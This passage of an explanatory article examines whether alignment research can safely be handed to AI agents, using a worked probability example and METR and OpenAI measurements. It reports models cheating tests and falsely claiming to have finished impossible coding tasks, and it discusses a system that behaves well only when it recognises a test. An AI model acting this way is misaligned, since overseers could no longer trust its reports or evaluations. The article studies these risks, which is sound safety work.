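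These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors get past reviewers in either kind of research. They cite evidence that two models sometimes passed off bad work as good, especially on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that careful reviewers would have been fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

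The second premise has better support, because science has gone through long periods in which most experts were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it after experiments and a new theory contradicted the idea.

### Ten reassuring papers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the danger of combining evidence. Suppose a company initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its AI researchers write ten papers, each testing the system in a different way. If the system is safe, each paper has an 80% chance of reaching a reassuring result. If it is unsafe, the chance is 40%. All ten papers reach reassuring results.

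Each result is twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The chance that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to

1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten papers assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and that the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. In that case, each paper has an 80% chance of being reassuring even if the system is unsafe.

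| | Chance of ten reassuring papers |
|---|---|
| The system is safe | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7% |
| The system is unsafe | 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.08% |

Since the company began with even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is now

1.08 / (1.08 + 10.7) ≈ 9%

This is more than 90 times the earlier estimate, although the ten results are the same. A reviewer could check every paper and find no mistake in the code, the statistics or the reasoning, because the error comes from treating the papers as independent.

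More papers of the same kind hardly help, as the next table shows.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Risk after 5 papers | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

The company would learn much more by testing the assumption. If the system in this example is unsafe despite ten reassuring papers, there is a 99% chance that the assumption has failed. One good study of whether the system recognises tests could therefore be worth more than another 90 papers that assume the answer.

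Real assessments are harder than this because the company has no list of shared assumptions with probabilities attached. Some are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may be so common in the field that nobody states them. A language model that could find these would be very useful, but it would have to notice something missing from every paper it read, and models have often done poorly at noticing omissions.

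Bowkis and colleagues also consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to track. But somebody has to choose the papers. If a model chooses them, the company is relying on the same judgement it was trying to avoid.

### Would human researchers do any better?

One reply is that human researchers also share assumptions, approve convincing mistakes and run short of time. Leike similarly argues that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they can't safely adopt proposals from human researchers either.

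Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains such errors, but claim that automation will make them worse. Whether that is a reason to avoid automation depends on the alternative. If a company would otherwise delay the new system until human researchers had studied it thoroughly, automated research with hidden errors could be more dangerous. If the company would otherwise release the system after only a little human research, even imperfect automated research might reduce the risk, as long as it didn't make the company overconfident.

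An experiment could help settle how well people catch these errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* suggests having one team prompt an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty work without warning them. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones. The post's author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar approach might.

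### How good is the judgement of research agents?

A more hopeful reply is that the models' judgement is improving. Their scores for rating conceptual arguments have risen steadily since late 2024. Several of the premises above would be weaker if a model could judge research as well as the best experts.

Recent evidence suggests that models' judgement still lags behind their other skills. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found this gap early in 2026, even though agents could by then complete easily checked software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

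METR tested models' judgement again in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included a task of designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

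The failure to design useful evaluations matters a great deal for the automation plan because Anthropic thinks this work could become the bottleneck. In both of Anthropic's experiments, people supplied the evaluation and the agents supplied the methods. METR's result suggests that this division of labour was necessary. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human-designed evaluations the same staff consider useful, because experts can be hard to please.

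OpenAI's figures show rapid progress on ordinary research tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |

Coding agents' success varied a lot by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

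None of these percentages measures whether an agent can judge research. OpenAI also interviewed its researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

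The gap in judgement is real, but it may not last. A company would be making a mistake if it relied on the gap lasting or assumed it had already closed. The safest course is to repeat tests like METR's with each new model.

### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith proposes to address the evaluation problem by automating the checkable research first. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments, and some of these would improve the tools for judging everything else, such as methods for detecting hidden goals or predicting how training will generalise. The April experiment is an example, because a method that lets a strong student learn well from a flawed teacher might later help to train automated researchers on fuzzy tasks, with people as the flawed teacher.

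Checkable work still needs checking. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised another 14. Mathematics is about as checkable as research gets, and the errors were found quickly, which gives some support to Carlsmith's order of work.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that crisp and fuzzy work can be separated so neatly. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic test and whether a strange response counts as a failure. The result may be a simple number, such as "3 failures in 1,000 tests", but it depends on all of these decisions. People who accept the number without examining the decisions behind it hand over some of the judgement they meant to keep.

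Bowkis and colleagues also question whether success on checkable work would carry over to work that can't be checked. Suppose a company trains an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn enough to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. The company can't easily find out, because it would need a way to grade the new tests to measure how well the skill carried over.

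Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate between models tries to do, has a similar limit. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Even if people answer every smaller question correctly, they still have to combine the answers, and the ten-paper estimate went wrong at that step.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems whose answers somebody already knows. For example, researchers could choose questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, then see whether non-specialists with AI help reach the specialist's answer. They could also give an agent the notes from a research project that finished after its training data ended and see whether it continues the project sensibly. To test how agents combine evidence, researchers could ask them to forecast groups of events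 that tend to happen together. An agent that treated the events as independent would reveal this by being overconfident.

All of this takes time, and the same agents speed up the development of more capable AI. This problem, which Leike recognised in 2022, arises because much of the daily work in alignment research is similar to other machine-learning research. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably in large part because of help from AI. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each test for them would take just as long.

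Starting with the checkable work therefore helps only if enough time remains for the rest. This is one reason Carlsmith, who favours automating alignment research, also thinks developers may need to hold back more capable systems while the research catches up.
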